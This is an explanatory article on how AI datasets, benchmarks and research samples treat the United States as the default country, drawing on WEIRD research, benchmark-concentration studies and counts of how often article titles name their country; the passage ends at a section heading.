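# The United States as the default social context in AI datasets and benchmarks

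## What it means for the United States to be the default

Much of the data used to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems comes from the United States, and researchers often treat American facts, customs and social categories as the general case and other countries as variations on it. The United States is then the default country, meaning the one whose facts and norms people or AI systems apply when nobody has named a country.

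In 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT was given a story about a couple who tipped 4% at a restaurant in Madrid. It suggested that they were frugal, on a tight budget or unhappy with the service. That would be a reasonable guess in Chicago, but The Conversation explained that ChatGPT had followed the North American standard of 15 to 25% and ignored the Spanish norm, which is not to tip. Worldcrunch quoted Rubén Sánchez of the Spanish consumer association FACUA on the local view that a tip is "a question of gratitude, not of obligation".

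ChatGPT made a similar mistake with a story about guests who arrived for dinner at 8:30 p.m. It offered reasons why they were late, although the story never gave the time of the invitation. It probably filled that gap by assuming an American dinner hour of about six o'clock. The mistake in the restaurant story is worse because the story named Madrid and the answer still followed the American custom. A sensible default should give way to better information. We can't tell from two anecdotes how often this happens, but researchers have since run systematic tests of what models assume.

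### Three claims that come apart

Someone who complains of American bias in AI may mean that American data is over-represented, taking up a larger share of a dataset than some neutral baseline would give it. They may also mean that researchers and models use American data as the standard against which they describe everyone else, or that someone is harmed. Over-representation alone doesn't establish either of the other two.

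Suppose 70% of the recordings in a speech dataset come from Americans, every recording is labeled by country, and the developers report accuracy for each country. The dataset is lopsided, but nobody is using the American recordings to represent speakers from other countries.

Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, imagine that psychologists could collect data from every person alive. The psychologists would still bring their own assumptions to the data, for instance that an explanation of behaviour should look for processes inside the individual. Similarly, an AI test could include questions from every country in proportion to its population and still use an answer key written only by American graders.

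Treating the United States as the default is also distinct from causing harm. A program that helps Americans with their tax returns can learn only from American tax questions, and treat American law as the only law, without hurting anyone unless its maker sells it abroad. A medical dataset with a fair share of Indian records and no default country will still hurt Indian patients if a faulty scanner garbled the doses.

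In the Madrid case, the first two claims look plausible. The Conversation's article reports that 59% of websites were in English in January 2023, and it attributes most English text online to users in the United States. The harm was slight. The article also raises concerns about software that screens job applicants, tenants and benefit claimants, but it says only that "one can imagine" discrimination there, and a claim of harm needs evidence about the people affected.

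### Prototypes and unmarked cases

One country can come to stand for the general case without anyone deciding that it should. Part of the explanation comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who showed in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. They rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and such ratings predict how people perform on other tasks involving the category. The member that people treat as most typical is called the prototype. People who hear that there is a bird in the garden will picture something like a robin, even though they know that penguins are birds. Something similar seems to happen in image generators. When a user asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for a picture of a breakfast, it produced pancakes, bacon and eggs.

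Prototypes differ from place to place, and they are not always based on resemblance. American undergraduates consider the robin typical because it shares many features with other birds. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reports that Itza Maya villagers consider the wild turkey typical because it matters so much in their culture, even though it looks less like other birds than many species do.

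Linguists have a related idea called markedness. "Lion" is unmarked and can refer to an animal of either sex, while "lioness" is marked, with a suffix that limits it to females. Similarly, when a sentence mentions "users" and "Nigerian users", the word "users" on its own often means Americans.

One measure of this is how often the titles of research articles name the country studied. *Revisiting North-South Disparities in Naming Practices* (Castro Torres, 2024) covers 11.9 million articles from five social sciences and history whose abstracts mention a country. Articles about the United States were the least likely to name their country in the title. Articles about China were between 1.8 and 2.7 times as likely to do so, depending on the discipline, after adjustment for title length, number of authors and year. In psychology, only about a fifth of articles about the United States named it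 in the title.

The amount of research on the United States does not seem to explain why the country goes unnamed. China was the most frequently mentioned country in four of the six disciplines, including psychology and economics, and authors kept naming it. A country can therefore be studied heavily without being treated as the default. Castro Torres acknowledges that authors who leave "American" out of a title may also leave it out of the abstract, so the method probably undercounts American research. That makes China's lead uncertain, but articles that never mention the United States would only widen the gap in naming.

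The unstated default can also be narrower than a whole country. *Researchers assume white Americans are more representative of humankind than other groups* (Warren, 2020) describes work by Bobby Cheon and colleagues, who examined 945 psychology titles that specified a minority group within the country of study. About 85% of these concerned the United States. The team found only 32 titles that specified white Americans.

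### Where "WEIRD" comes from

Much of the vocabulary for this subject goes back to a 2010 review by Henrich and colleagues. They coined the acronym WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, to describe the people whom psychologists and behavioural economists mostly study. Researchers have since applied the term to participants in studies presented at computing conferences.

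The review first shows that psychology's samples are narrow. In leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 68% of the subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries. Psychologists had joked for decades that theirs was a science of college students, but students might have behaved much like everyone else. Henrich and colleagues then made a more original point. They compared the results of studies that had given the same task to different populations, and argued that WEIRD people are frequently outliers.

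Their economic evidence shows the pattern. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Students in industrialised countries typically offer 40 to 50% and often reject offers below about 30%. Theorists had read this as a sign that the whole species evolved an instinct for fairness. In the Dictator Game, the second player can't reject the offer, so any offer is a gift. When researchers ran this game in 15 societies, American adults made the highest average offers, nearly double those of the Hadza (foragers in Tanzania) and the Tsimane (who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon). Henrich and colleagues point out that if the theorists had been Tsimane and had only Tsimane data, they would have concluded that a model of purely self-interested players predicts behaviour in the Ultimatum Game fairly well.

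This is far from showing that minds differ everywhere. The review lists many similarities across populations, such as the ability to tell colours apart and the broad structure of personality, and takes no position on what causes the differences. It concentrates on traits that researchers had assumed to be universal, and it acknowledges that for most phenomena nobody has the data to say how unusual WEIRD people are. It even defends using all-WEIRD samples to test whether humans ever do a certain thing, because people from any population can show that they do.

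Researchers have also challenged some of the review's evidence, including its most famous example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates saw a strong effect, and San foragers of the Kalahari apparently saw none. Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that the illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. It appears in other animals and in people born blind who later gained sight. The old field data are also inconsistent. In one early study, two groups from the jungles of India saw the illusion more strongly than the English did. Researchers still debate whether culture affects vision, but the illusion is now weak evidence that it does.

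Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, raise a different objection to the games. They suggest that people in different societies may interpret the situation differently, without any deep difference in psychology. This is a serious worry for a theory of human nature, but it offers less reassurance to anyone assembling a dataset. If people in two countries interpret the same question differently, for whatever reason, the answers from one cannot stand in for the answers from the other.

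### American, Western, English-speaking

WEIRD is a label for a group of countries, so a finding about the group may not hold for the United States in particular. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs report that 68% of psychology samples in 2003–2007 came from the United States, 14% from other English-speaking countries and 13% from the rest of Europe. In 2014–2018 the figures were 62, 14 and 17%. The Western total barely moved, from 95 to 93%, while the American share declined modestly and the rest of Europe made up most of the difference. In developmental psychology, *Child development research draws predominantly from North America* (2026) found only modest shifts in global diversity over the past decade, with most participants still from North America, particularly the United States.

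The word "Western" is itself ambiguous. Henrich and colleagues count all of Europe as Western when they report that 96% of subjects were Western. But when they compare Western with non-Western people, a footnote defines "Western" as north-western Europe plus societies of British descent, and doesn't list Spain. The couple in Madrid are Western by the first definition but only doubtfully by the second. Neither definition would have prevented ChatGPT's mistake, which was specifically North American.

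India and Nigeria have many millions of English speakers, so a corpus entirely in English could, in principle, leave out most American assumptions. Americans also differ from one another. In the Dictator Game, adults in Missouri gave away 47% of the money on average, while first-year students gave away 32%. The Association for Psychological Science has published a warning that comparisons of WEIRD with non-WEIRD samples can mislead because they ignore the variety within each country.

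### Over-represented compared with what?

Whether a country has too large a share of a dataset can depend on which of several baselines that share is compared with. In an invented world of ten countries and a billion people, a dataset has 1,000 questions in one language, and 300 of them come from country A. Country A has 50 million people, all of whom speak that language. The last column divides A's share of the dataset, 30%, by its share under each baseline, so 1 means an exact match.

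| Baseline | Country A's part of the total | Baseline share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every country | 1 of 10 countries | 10% | 3.0 |
| World population | 50 of 1,000 million people | 5% | 6.0 |
| Speakers of the language | 50 of 200 million speakers | 25% | 1.2 |
| Internet users | 48 of 600 million users | 8% | 3.75 |
| The product's actual users | 24 of 60 million users | 40% | 0.75 |

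The same 300 questions are six times too many if judged by population, about right if judged by language, and too few if judged by who uses the product.

None of these baselines is neutral in every setting. Equal shares for every country give a tiny island state as much room as India. A count of internet users leaves out everyone who is offline. The product's own users may be a practical baseline for a firm with a purely domestic market, but a product that works badly abroad will attract few users there, and their small number will then seem to justify the data that put them off. World population suits claims about people in general, which is why it suits the WEIRD critique. In psychology, 96% of subjects came from countries with 12% of the world's population, a ratio of 8. For the rest of the world the ratio was about 0.05. A person in the first group was therefore about 176 times as likely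 to appear in a study.

### How a language model is built

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is built in several stages, and an American default can enter at any of them. Developers first collect a pretraining corpus, an enormous body of text that comes largely from the web, and use quality filters, which are rules or classifiers, to decide which pages to keep. They then train the model to predict the next word, and in the process it picks up facts and associations, such as how much diners usually tip. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet good at following requests. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, example answers, and judgements about which of two answers is better. Some of those judgements come from other software and some from annotators, people whom the developers pay or recruit to label data and rate answers.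 This produces an instruction-tuned model, the sort that the public uses. Along the way, researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a scoring rule.

By early 2024 ChatGPT was pointing out cultural differences when users asked it to judge a tip. The Conversation's article could not establish why. A newer version may have trained on more text, since the web has many tipping guides in English, or OpenAI may have patched its answers about tipping. A patch like that would not correct its answers about other customs, such as dinner times. Benchmark scores would distinguish the two explanations only if the test also covered those customs.

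## How datasets from a few places become benchmarks

A single researcher can write a benchmark about tipping and dinner times around the world, but getting other researchers to use it is much harder. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and image tasks, only about half of which had results from three or more points in time. Among the language datasets in the paper's source, the most popular 10% appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. If one country is the default context in those few popular datasets, it will also be the default in much of the field's testing, however many alternatives exist.

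### From release to standard

A benchmark usually begins as one team's solution to its own problem. The team collects examples with known answers, publishes them with a scoring rule such as the percentage of correct answers, and reports how well a few existing systems do. Anyone who builds a new system can then run it on the same examples and compare the scores. Government funders brought this practice into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when funding and confidence had largely disappeared, because they wanted to see what their grants were producing.

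*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), the first quantitative study of benchmarking across the whole field, helps to explain why researchers keep returning to the same few datasets. Suppose a team in Nairobi builds a system that answers farmers' questions and tests it on questions from Kenyan farmers. Reviewers will want to know whether the system beats its rivals, but nobody has run the rivals on the Kenyan questions. The team can do that itself, at its own expense, or report a score on a benchmark that everyone already uses. Koch and colleagues argue that researchers gain credibility by competing on a well-known dataset, even when one closer to the problem would be technically more suitable. Each paper that uses the well-known dataset also adds another score to compare with, which gives the next team more reason to use it.

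Researchers also use popular datasets for tasks the makers never had in mind. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, came out in 2009 as a test of whether programs could recognise and locate objects. Researchers later used it to evaluate programs that generate pictures. Only 7.49% of the image-generation papers in the study used datasets designed for that task. Photographs that are good enough for testing whether a program can tell a cake from a hat could be a poor guide to what a wedding looks like, and researchers who reuse them may never ask where they came from.

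Some fields borrow datasets from other tasks much more than others do. In half of the computer-vision communities, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved borrowed datasets, while in half of the language communities, less than 27.4% did. In the typical task, researchers used borrowed datasets more than task-specific ones, even though 62.5% of the different datasets had been created specifically for that task.

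The makers of a popular benchmark gain from its popularity. Koch and colleagues describe this as a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for how recognition goes to those who already have it. A famous laboratory can attract users to its next dataset more easily than an obscure one can. It also has the resources to build that dataset, which may take a great deal of labour or require data that few institutions have, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that this arrangement marginalises researchers in poorer institutions and regions. Leaderboard rankings often reflect resources as much as ingenuity, and the field treats locally grounded evaluation and work on low-resource languages as less important.

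There are still good reasons to share benchmarks. When a rich institution pays to build a dataset and gives it away, the Nairobi team can test its system for almost nothing. If everyone used a different test, researchers would also struggle to tell whether the field was making progress. Concentrating on a few datasets is therefore not a fault in itself, but researchers who choose a dataset for its convenience may also adopt the country it treats as the default.

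*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) uses a simulation to examine how new benchmarks affect the dominance of existing ones. At each step, a researcher either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one. The chance of picking a benchmark grows with its past popularity raised to the power of 1.5, so a benchmark with four times the popularity is eight times as likely to be picked, before a penalty for overuse. When almost no new benchmarks appeared in the simulation, a single benchmark took over, and a heavier penalty for overuse made little difference. Even a low rate of new benchmarks was enough to break up the monopoly.

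The simulation does not include countries. If Google and Stanford published all the new benchmarks, researchers would spread their attention over more tests, but the tests would still come from the same places. Koch and colleagues welcomed a new track for dataset papers at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, but thought that rewarding people for making datasets might not be enough. They also wanted substantial funding for dataset work at less-resourced institutions. The NeurIPS 2026 programme has an "Evaluations & Datasets" track, so the incentive to publish such work remains.

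### Measuring concentration

Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets that researchers at Facebook AI Research created and the wider community helped to fill. They counted one "usage" whenever a paper used a dataset. Their first analysis covers 49,008 usages in 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition, and follows the trend from 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

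$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses per dataset. The numerator adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets. If researchers use every dataset equally often, the differences are all zero and so is the coefficient.

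Suppose researchers have used a task's five datasets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times, an average of 20. The numerator of the Gini coefficient is the sum of the differences between every pair of datasets, counted in both directions. The most used dataset differs from the others by 40, 50, 55 and 55, which makes 200. The second differs from the three less used ones by 10, 15 and 15, which makes 40. The third differs from the last two by 5 each, which makes 10, and the last two are equal. The differences add up to 250, so the numerator is 500. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 20, or 1,000, so the Gini coefficient is 0.50.

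With five datasets, this formula can't go above 0.80, even if one dataset gets all the usages. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the result by $n/(n-1)$. In the example, this factor is 5/4, so the corrected coefficient is 0.625.

Real tasks looked much like the example, with a median Gini coefficient of 0.60 by 2020. In a statistical model that adjusted for each task's size and age, the estimated rise between 2015 and 2020 was 0.113. Language tasks were the exception, with a smaller rise that became a fall in some versions of the model. The catalogue contained only 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, but those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so the study probably missed few influential datasets.

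A Gini coefficient is easy to misread. Suppose a researcher in Ghana adds a sixth dataset to the example, and one paper uses it. The field is now slightly more varied, but the uncorrected coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.57 because there is one more dataset that hardly anyone uses. The coefficient also does not measure where datasets come from, so it would be the same if the dataset with 60 usages came from Accra instead of Princeton.

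### Who made the popular datasets

The study's third analysis, which covers 43,140 usages of 1,933 datasets, addresses geography. Each dataset was credited to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from just twelve institutions, which Koch and colleagues describe as elite and primarily Western, accounted for more than half of all usages.

When the team relaxed its rules for matching papers with datasets, the count grew to 78,289 usages, and only nine institutions accounted for half of them. In order, these were Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, the Max Planck institutes, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Seven of the nine are in the United States. In this wider count, the Gini coefficient across institutions rose from 0.38 in 2011 to 0.80 in 2020.

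This is good evidence that American institutions made a very large share of the datasets the field relied on. It doesn't quite show that they made most of them, because two of the nine institutions are outside the United States and the other half of the usages were of datasets from institutions further down the list.

A count by institution shows even less about what the datasets contain. It treats both KITTI and the Penn Treebank, two of the eight datasets in the catalogue with more than 500 usages, as American. The Toyota institute in Chicago probably owes its place to KITTI, which consists of recordings for self-driving cars that its makers collected by driving around Karlsruhe in Germany. The Penn Treebank comes from the University of Pennsylvania and is largely made up of articles from the *Wall Street Journal*.

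### Where language-model benchmarks come from

The figures from Koch and colleagues stop before ChatGPT's release, and researchers have since replaced many of the benchmarks from that period. Cebrian and colleagues studied newer ones, using the company Evidently AI's registry of 248 language-model benchmarks as it stood in June 2025. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of these benchmarks, and the Gini coefficient across countries was 0.889. The institutions with the most links to benchmarks and their authors were Google, Microsoft, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley. Two Chinese universities, Tsinghua and Peking, were also in the top ten. The team found no statistically significant change in concentration over time.

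The team behind these numbers identified where authors worked by giving Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash each paper's title and year and asking for the author's institution and country. When the model can't identify the institution, it may well name a famous American university, which would be an example of the bias being studied. The registry also favours English-first projects with public code and data, so it probably misses benchmarks from smaller countries.

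The figures for the influence of single institutions look even less reliable. Cebrian and colleagues credit the leading institution with about 31% of all benchmark influence and report a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, of 0.042. But 0.31 squared alone is 0.096, so the two figures can't both be right. The ranking of countries doesn't depend on either number, and it fits what Koch and colleagues found by other means.

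Language further limits which datasets become benchmarks. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) reports that the overwhelming majority of evaluation datasets are developed primarily for English. It proposes a European registry that would describe existing benchmarks uniformly and reveal gaps. This registry would also make it easier to check how much the American lead depends on which benchmarks an English-first registry includes.

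### Does an American benchmark assume America?

For some tasks, but not others, we can infer that a test takes America for granted from the fact that Americans made it.

A benchmark made in the United States does not always assume an American social context, and code is the clearest example. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which is among the best-connected benchmarks in the registry, asks a model to write short Python functions. Its English instructions could put a model trained mainly on Indonesian at a linguistic disadvantage, but the right answers are the same in every country. LegalBench, a collection led from Stanford that is also in the registry's top ten, by contrast deals largely with American law. A model could do well on it while knowing little about what makes a contract valid in France.

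Mathematical proofs are as safe from location bias as code is, but school word problems are less so, because someone has to choose the people and places in them. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) analysed the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and the data from 20, and reported prominent location biases in mathematics and science as well as in general knowledge. In a mathematics problem, the location usually won't affect the score, because the arithmetic is the same whether someone buys apples in Boston or Mumbai.

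Occasionally the answer depends on the country. Suppose a question asks how much a customer pays for a shirt when the price tag is 20 and the sales tax is 5%. An American will probably say 21, because American shops add the tax at the till. A German may say 20, because German price tags already include it. If only 21 is marked correct, the solver has to assume the shop is in the United States, although the question looks like simple arithmetic.

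Questions about facts leave much more room for a default country, but the developer's home country can still be a poor guide to what the questions cover. SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions made by OpenAI, an American company. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that 2.70% of them, or about 117, came from one rater's preoccupation with founding dates in Colombia.

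Zahra and colleagues point out that the Colombian questions inflate the apparent coverage of the Global South, and this seems right. A model that has memorised a hundred Colombian founding dates may still be useless to a Colombian who wants to know how to register a business. The example also shows how much a benchmark can depend on one person's interests, an influence that a count of institutions would miss.

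Some benchmarks use questions written by the public. On Chatbot Arena, which began at Berkeley, users put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. In a sample of 600 conversations, Zahra and colleagues found that 76.3% of the prompts were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. If the Arena favours American expectations, this is probably more because of who votes than where its founders worked.

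So the country where a benchmark was made is only a clue to its social context, though a strong one when the right answers depend on local law or custom and the makers wrote those answers themselves. The content of MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, is consistent with where its makers are based. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* cites a finding that 84.9% of its questions requiring geographical knowledge focus on North America or Europe. For other benchmarks, we would want to know who wrote the questions and decided which answers were right, but *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* found that the makers disclose little about those people.

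### China as a second centre

More authors at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, now work in China than in the United States. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 for Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. The earlier edition used a much smaller sample, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all the accepted papers and also found that China had become the largest contributor.

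Other measures are more mixed. The table also includes figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, and from CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*, a news article about it.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors by place of work, 2025 | 34% | 41% | Carnegie Endowment |
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | Stanford HAI |
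| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| Responsible-AI papers at selected conferences, 2025 | 394 | 812 | CIW |

The United States still leads in notable models, which the research group Epoch AI selects for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates. South Korea came third with five, and no other country had more than one. The US lead in highly cited papers has shrunk quickly since 2021, when it had 64 and China had 33. In responsible AI, which includes research on bias, the balance between the two countries reversed within a single year. In 2024 the United States had 788 such papers and China had 322.

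The publication shares look low because 39.3% of the papers had no known country. Excluding those papers, China's share is about 29% and America's is about 12%. The missing country data may explain part of the gap between the survey and *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which puts China's share at nearly 36% by 2025.

Stanford HAI states that the United States is home to more AI talent than any other country, but the underlying data cover only 21 countries and leave out China, so they can't show whether the United States is ahead of it. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, though the two sources may define a researcher differently.

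All this weakens any claim that AI research is an American activity which other countries only observe. Whether it weakens the case that the United States is the default is less clear. China's part in making datasets isn't new, since the Chinese University of Hong Kong was already among the nine leading institutions in the older data. In face recognition, the US military, the Chinese government and corporations were the sole funders of four of the eight leading datasets.

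Many AI researchers in China have never studied or worked at American universities. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 researchers who wrote seven papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and found that more than half had never held an affiliation outside China.

But the number of researchers in a country is poor evidence about which country they treat as standard. Castro Torres's count of article titles suggested that a country can be prominent in research without becoming the default, and the same could be true of benchmarks. DeepSeek reported scores for its V3 model on MMLU as well as on C-Eval, a Chinese exam-style test. A Chinese developer that wants to compare itself with OpenAI has to use tests for which OpenAI has published scores, just as the team in Nairobi does. If American developers routinely reported scores on C-Eval, that would be much better evidence of a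 change in the standard than a count of authors.

Researchers also move between countries. Of the NeurIPS authors in the sample, 57% earned their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. For every American-educated researcher working in China, about 30 Chinese-educated researchers work in the United States. Many American benchmarks must therefore have makers who grew up in China. They could easily notice American assumptions that their colleagues miss, but they have the same reasons as everyone else to write for an American audience.

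China seems best described as a second centre, which has reduced the American share of research but not yet displaced American tests. This changes little for most other countries. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced the makers of 3,916 public datasets, most of them collections of text for post-training. Organisations in North America and Europe accounted for 93% of the text, while those in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the text, speech or video. Asian organisations accounted for 39% of the hours of speech, mainly because of one large dataset.

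The number of contributing countries has risen steadily to 67, but the Gini coefficients, at 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, have not improved significantly since 2013. A Gini coefficient can stay high simply because new countries contribute little data, as in the example of the imaginary dataset from Ghana. This does not as easily explain the low shares for Africa and South America. Those shares may be somewhat underestimated, because Longpre and colleagues assigned most organisations to the country of their headquarters, so a dataset from a Google office in Accra would count as American.

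## Study participants, annotators and the unnamed country

An institution's location is a poor guide to what its datasets contain, so researchers have also looked at the people in the data. For each paper in the proceedings of three computing conferences, they recorded which countries the participants came from.

### Counting participants at three conferences

CHI is the leading conference on how people use computers. Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021), in *How WEIRD is CHI?*, reviewed all 3,269 papers from 2016 to 2020 and found that 2,768 reported studies of people. Of the samples whose country they could identify, 73% were Western. No participants came from 102 of the world's 195 countries.

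The paper reports an American share of 45.82%, which it gets by dividing 493 American samples by 1,076 papers. But a paper can include samples from several countries, and American samples made up about 33% of the 1,507 in total. That share fell from 44% in 2018 to 25% in 2020. The conference's location can't fully explain the fall, because the share fell again in 2020, when the organisers had planned to meet in Hawaii. Location may still have played a part in 2019, when the conference was in Glasgow and may have attracted more European authors, since four out of five papers studied people in a country where at least one author worked.

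Researchers who publish at FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI, have more reason than most to worry about whom they study. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 416 papers from the conference, published from 2018 to 2022. Only 128 of them (30.8%) used data about people whose country was clear. Of those 128, 84% used only Western data and 63% used only American data.

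Ninety of the 128 papers relied entirely on existing datasets. The most popular were Adult, which comes from an American national survey and appeared in 23 papers, and COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records that appeared in 21. The team counted the people in a dataset once for each paper that used it, so the 1,000 people in a German credit dataset used by 13 papers became 13,000 participants. Counted this way, 93.6% of participants in the FAccT papers were American. That figure reflects the field's heavy reuse of a few datasets more than the number of Americans it has studied.

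According to the abstract, what diversity there was came from researchers who did their own interviews and surveys. Their data was slightly less Western than existing datasets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The third conference, ICWSM, covers social media research. *WEIRD ICWSM* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) collected 494 papers from 2018 to 2022 and analysed 420. Only 37% of these studied exclusively Western countries, and 27% studied only the United States. The table gives shares of papers for all three conferences, using the team's recalculation for CHI.

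| | CHI, 2016–2020 | FAccT, 2018–2022 | ICWSM, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 1,076 | 128 | 420 |
| Only Western participants | 76% | 84% | 37% |
| Only non-Western participants | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Both | 6% | 9% | 50% |

ICWSM seems far more international than the other two, and some of the difference is probably real. Its papers include studies of Belarusian politics on Telegram, health rumours on the Chinese site Weibo and Indian influencers on Twitter. But much of the difference comes from how the team treated papers that did not say where the users lived.

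The team assumed that the users in these 181 papers were spread across countries in the same proportions as the platform's users overall. In a made-up example, it treats a Twitter dataset of unknown origin as 80% American, 10% British, 8% Japanese and 2% Mexican. Since Japan counts as non-Western, a paper using this dataset goes into the "both" row, even if the dataset contains only tweets about an American election.

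If all 157 exclusively Western papers named a country, then without those 181 papers the exclusively Western share would be 157 out of 239, or about 66%, and the exclusively American share would rise from 27% to about 47%. The paper compares its 27% with 93.6% for FAccT and 54.8% for CHI, but those are shares of participants rather than papers. The comparable figure for FAccT is 63%.

### Papers that name no country

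Unreported countries are an even bigger problem at CHI. Linxen and colleagues could identify the participants' country in only 39% of the papers about people, including those where they had to infer it, for example from a mention of a "local university". The country is unknown for the other 1,692 papers, so the true share of papers with exclusively Western participants could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 1,692 are included, to 91%, if all of them are.

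The team considers its estimate conservative because authors rarely name the country when readers can assume it is the United States. This is plausible, and studies of article titles support it, but nobody can confirm it from papers that give no clue about the country.

At FAccT, the missing papers may have had the opposite effect. Septiandri and colleagues asked the owners of 42 datasets for missing details. Nineteen replied, but nine of those replies left the country unclear. The team had to exclude some papers that used FairFace and Labeled Faces in the Wild, two collections of photographs of people from several countries. Including them would probably have lowered the 84%.

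Studies still commonly leave out the country. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviews 421 studies of software that analyses students' comments about their teachers, published between 2015 and 2026, and 221 of them do not report the country. This omission is serious because what students are willing to write about a professor could easily differ between Texas and Vietnam.

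### How an unnamed country becomes the default

When authors name some countries and leave out others, they give readers a reason to generalise from some studies and not from others.

In another part of the psychology study that Warren describes, Bobby Cheon's team collected 2,088 titles that specified the participants' nationality, culture, race or ethnicity. Only 14.7% named Americans, while 34.8% named people from other WEIRD places and 50.5% named people from the rest of the world. Americans are the most studied group in psychology, so titles naming them should have been the most common if authors named every group equally often.

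These figures don't show how often studies of Americans identified their participants as American. Kahalon, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Mentioning the Sample's Country in the Article's Title Leads to Bias*, examined the titles of 855 articles from four psychology journals. The country appeared in the title of 5.9% of articles with American samples, 8.9% of those with other WEIRD samples and 47.5% of those with non-WEIRD samples. The last figure comes from only 40 articles, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The small difference between American and other WEIRD samples could be due to chance, so on this evidence, titles tend to omit the country for WEIRD samples in general, not just American ones.

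*North and South* (Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez, 2022), a much larger study, does separate them. It analysed 560,893 social-science articles in English whose abstracts named a country, and calculated how often the title named it too. After adjustment for factors such as title length and subject, an estimated 23% of articles about the United States named it in the title. Articles about the United Kingdom were 1.72 times as likely to name the country in the title, and articles about China 3.67 times as likely. The later study by Castro Torres, using a broader database, found a smaller gap for China but the same order of countries.

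Whether an article named the country depended much more on the region it was about than on where its authors worked. Articles about other regions were 1.39 to 1.62 times as likely to name the country as articles about Europe and North America. Having a first author in sub-Saharan Africa instead of Europe or North America multiplied the likelihood by only 1.08. Researchers outside the West therefore seem to follow much the same convention as those in it.

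The same pattern also appears within regions. Articles about Brazil, India and South Africa often name the country less than articles about their neighbours do. A country can apparently be the default in its region and still be treated as a special case globally.

Castro Torres tested whether American authors leave out "the United States" because they name a city, such as Chicago, instead. For the three largest cities in each of four countries, the share of articles that named the city in the title was 28.9% for American cities, 29.1% for British, 33.7% for Indian and 41.1% for Chinese. The gap is smaller than it is for countries, but American cities are still named least often.

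Because the United States dominates psychological research, it can easily be the most mentioned country even if most authors who study it never name it. *To Whom National Culture Matters* counted mentions in titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2020, and the United States was the most mentioned region in 41 journals, while Europe came first in only 11. Yet in *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, only 208 of 957 articles named any country in the title or abstract.

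A paper sometimes has good reason not to name a country. *Geodiversity of Research* (2023) finds 13,058 papers in hunger research by authors at American institutions that never mention the United States. Three quarters of them mention no country at all. Some may be about plant genetics or food chemistry, where there may be no country to name. Leaving out the country is much harder to justify in a study of how people behave.

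### Why authors leave the country out

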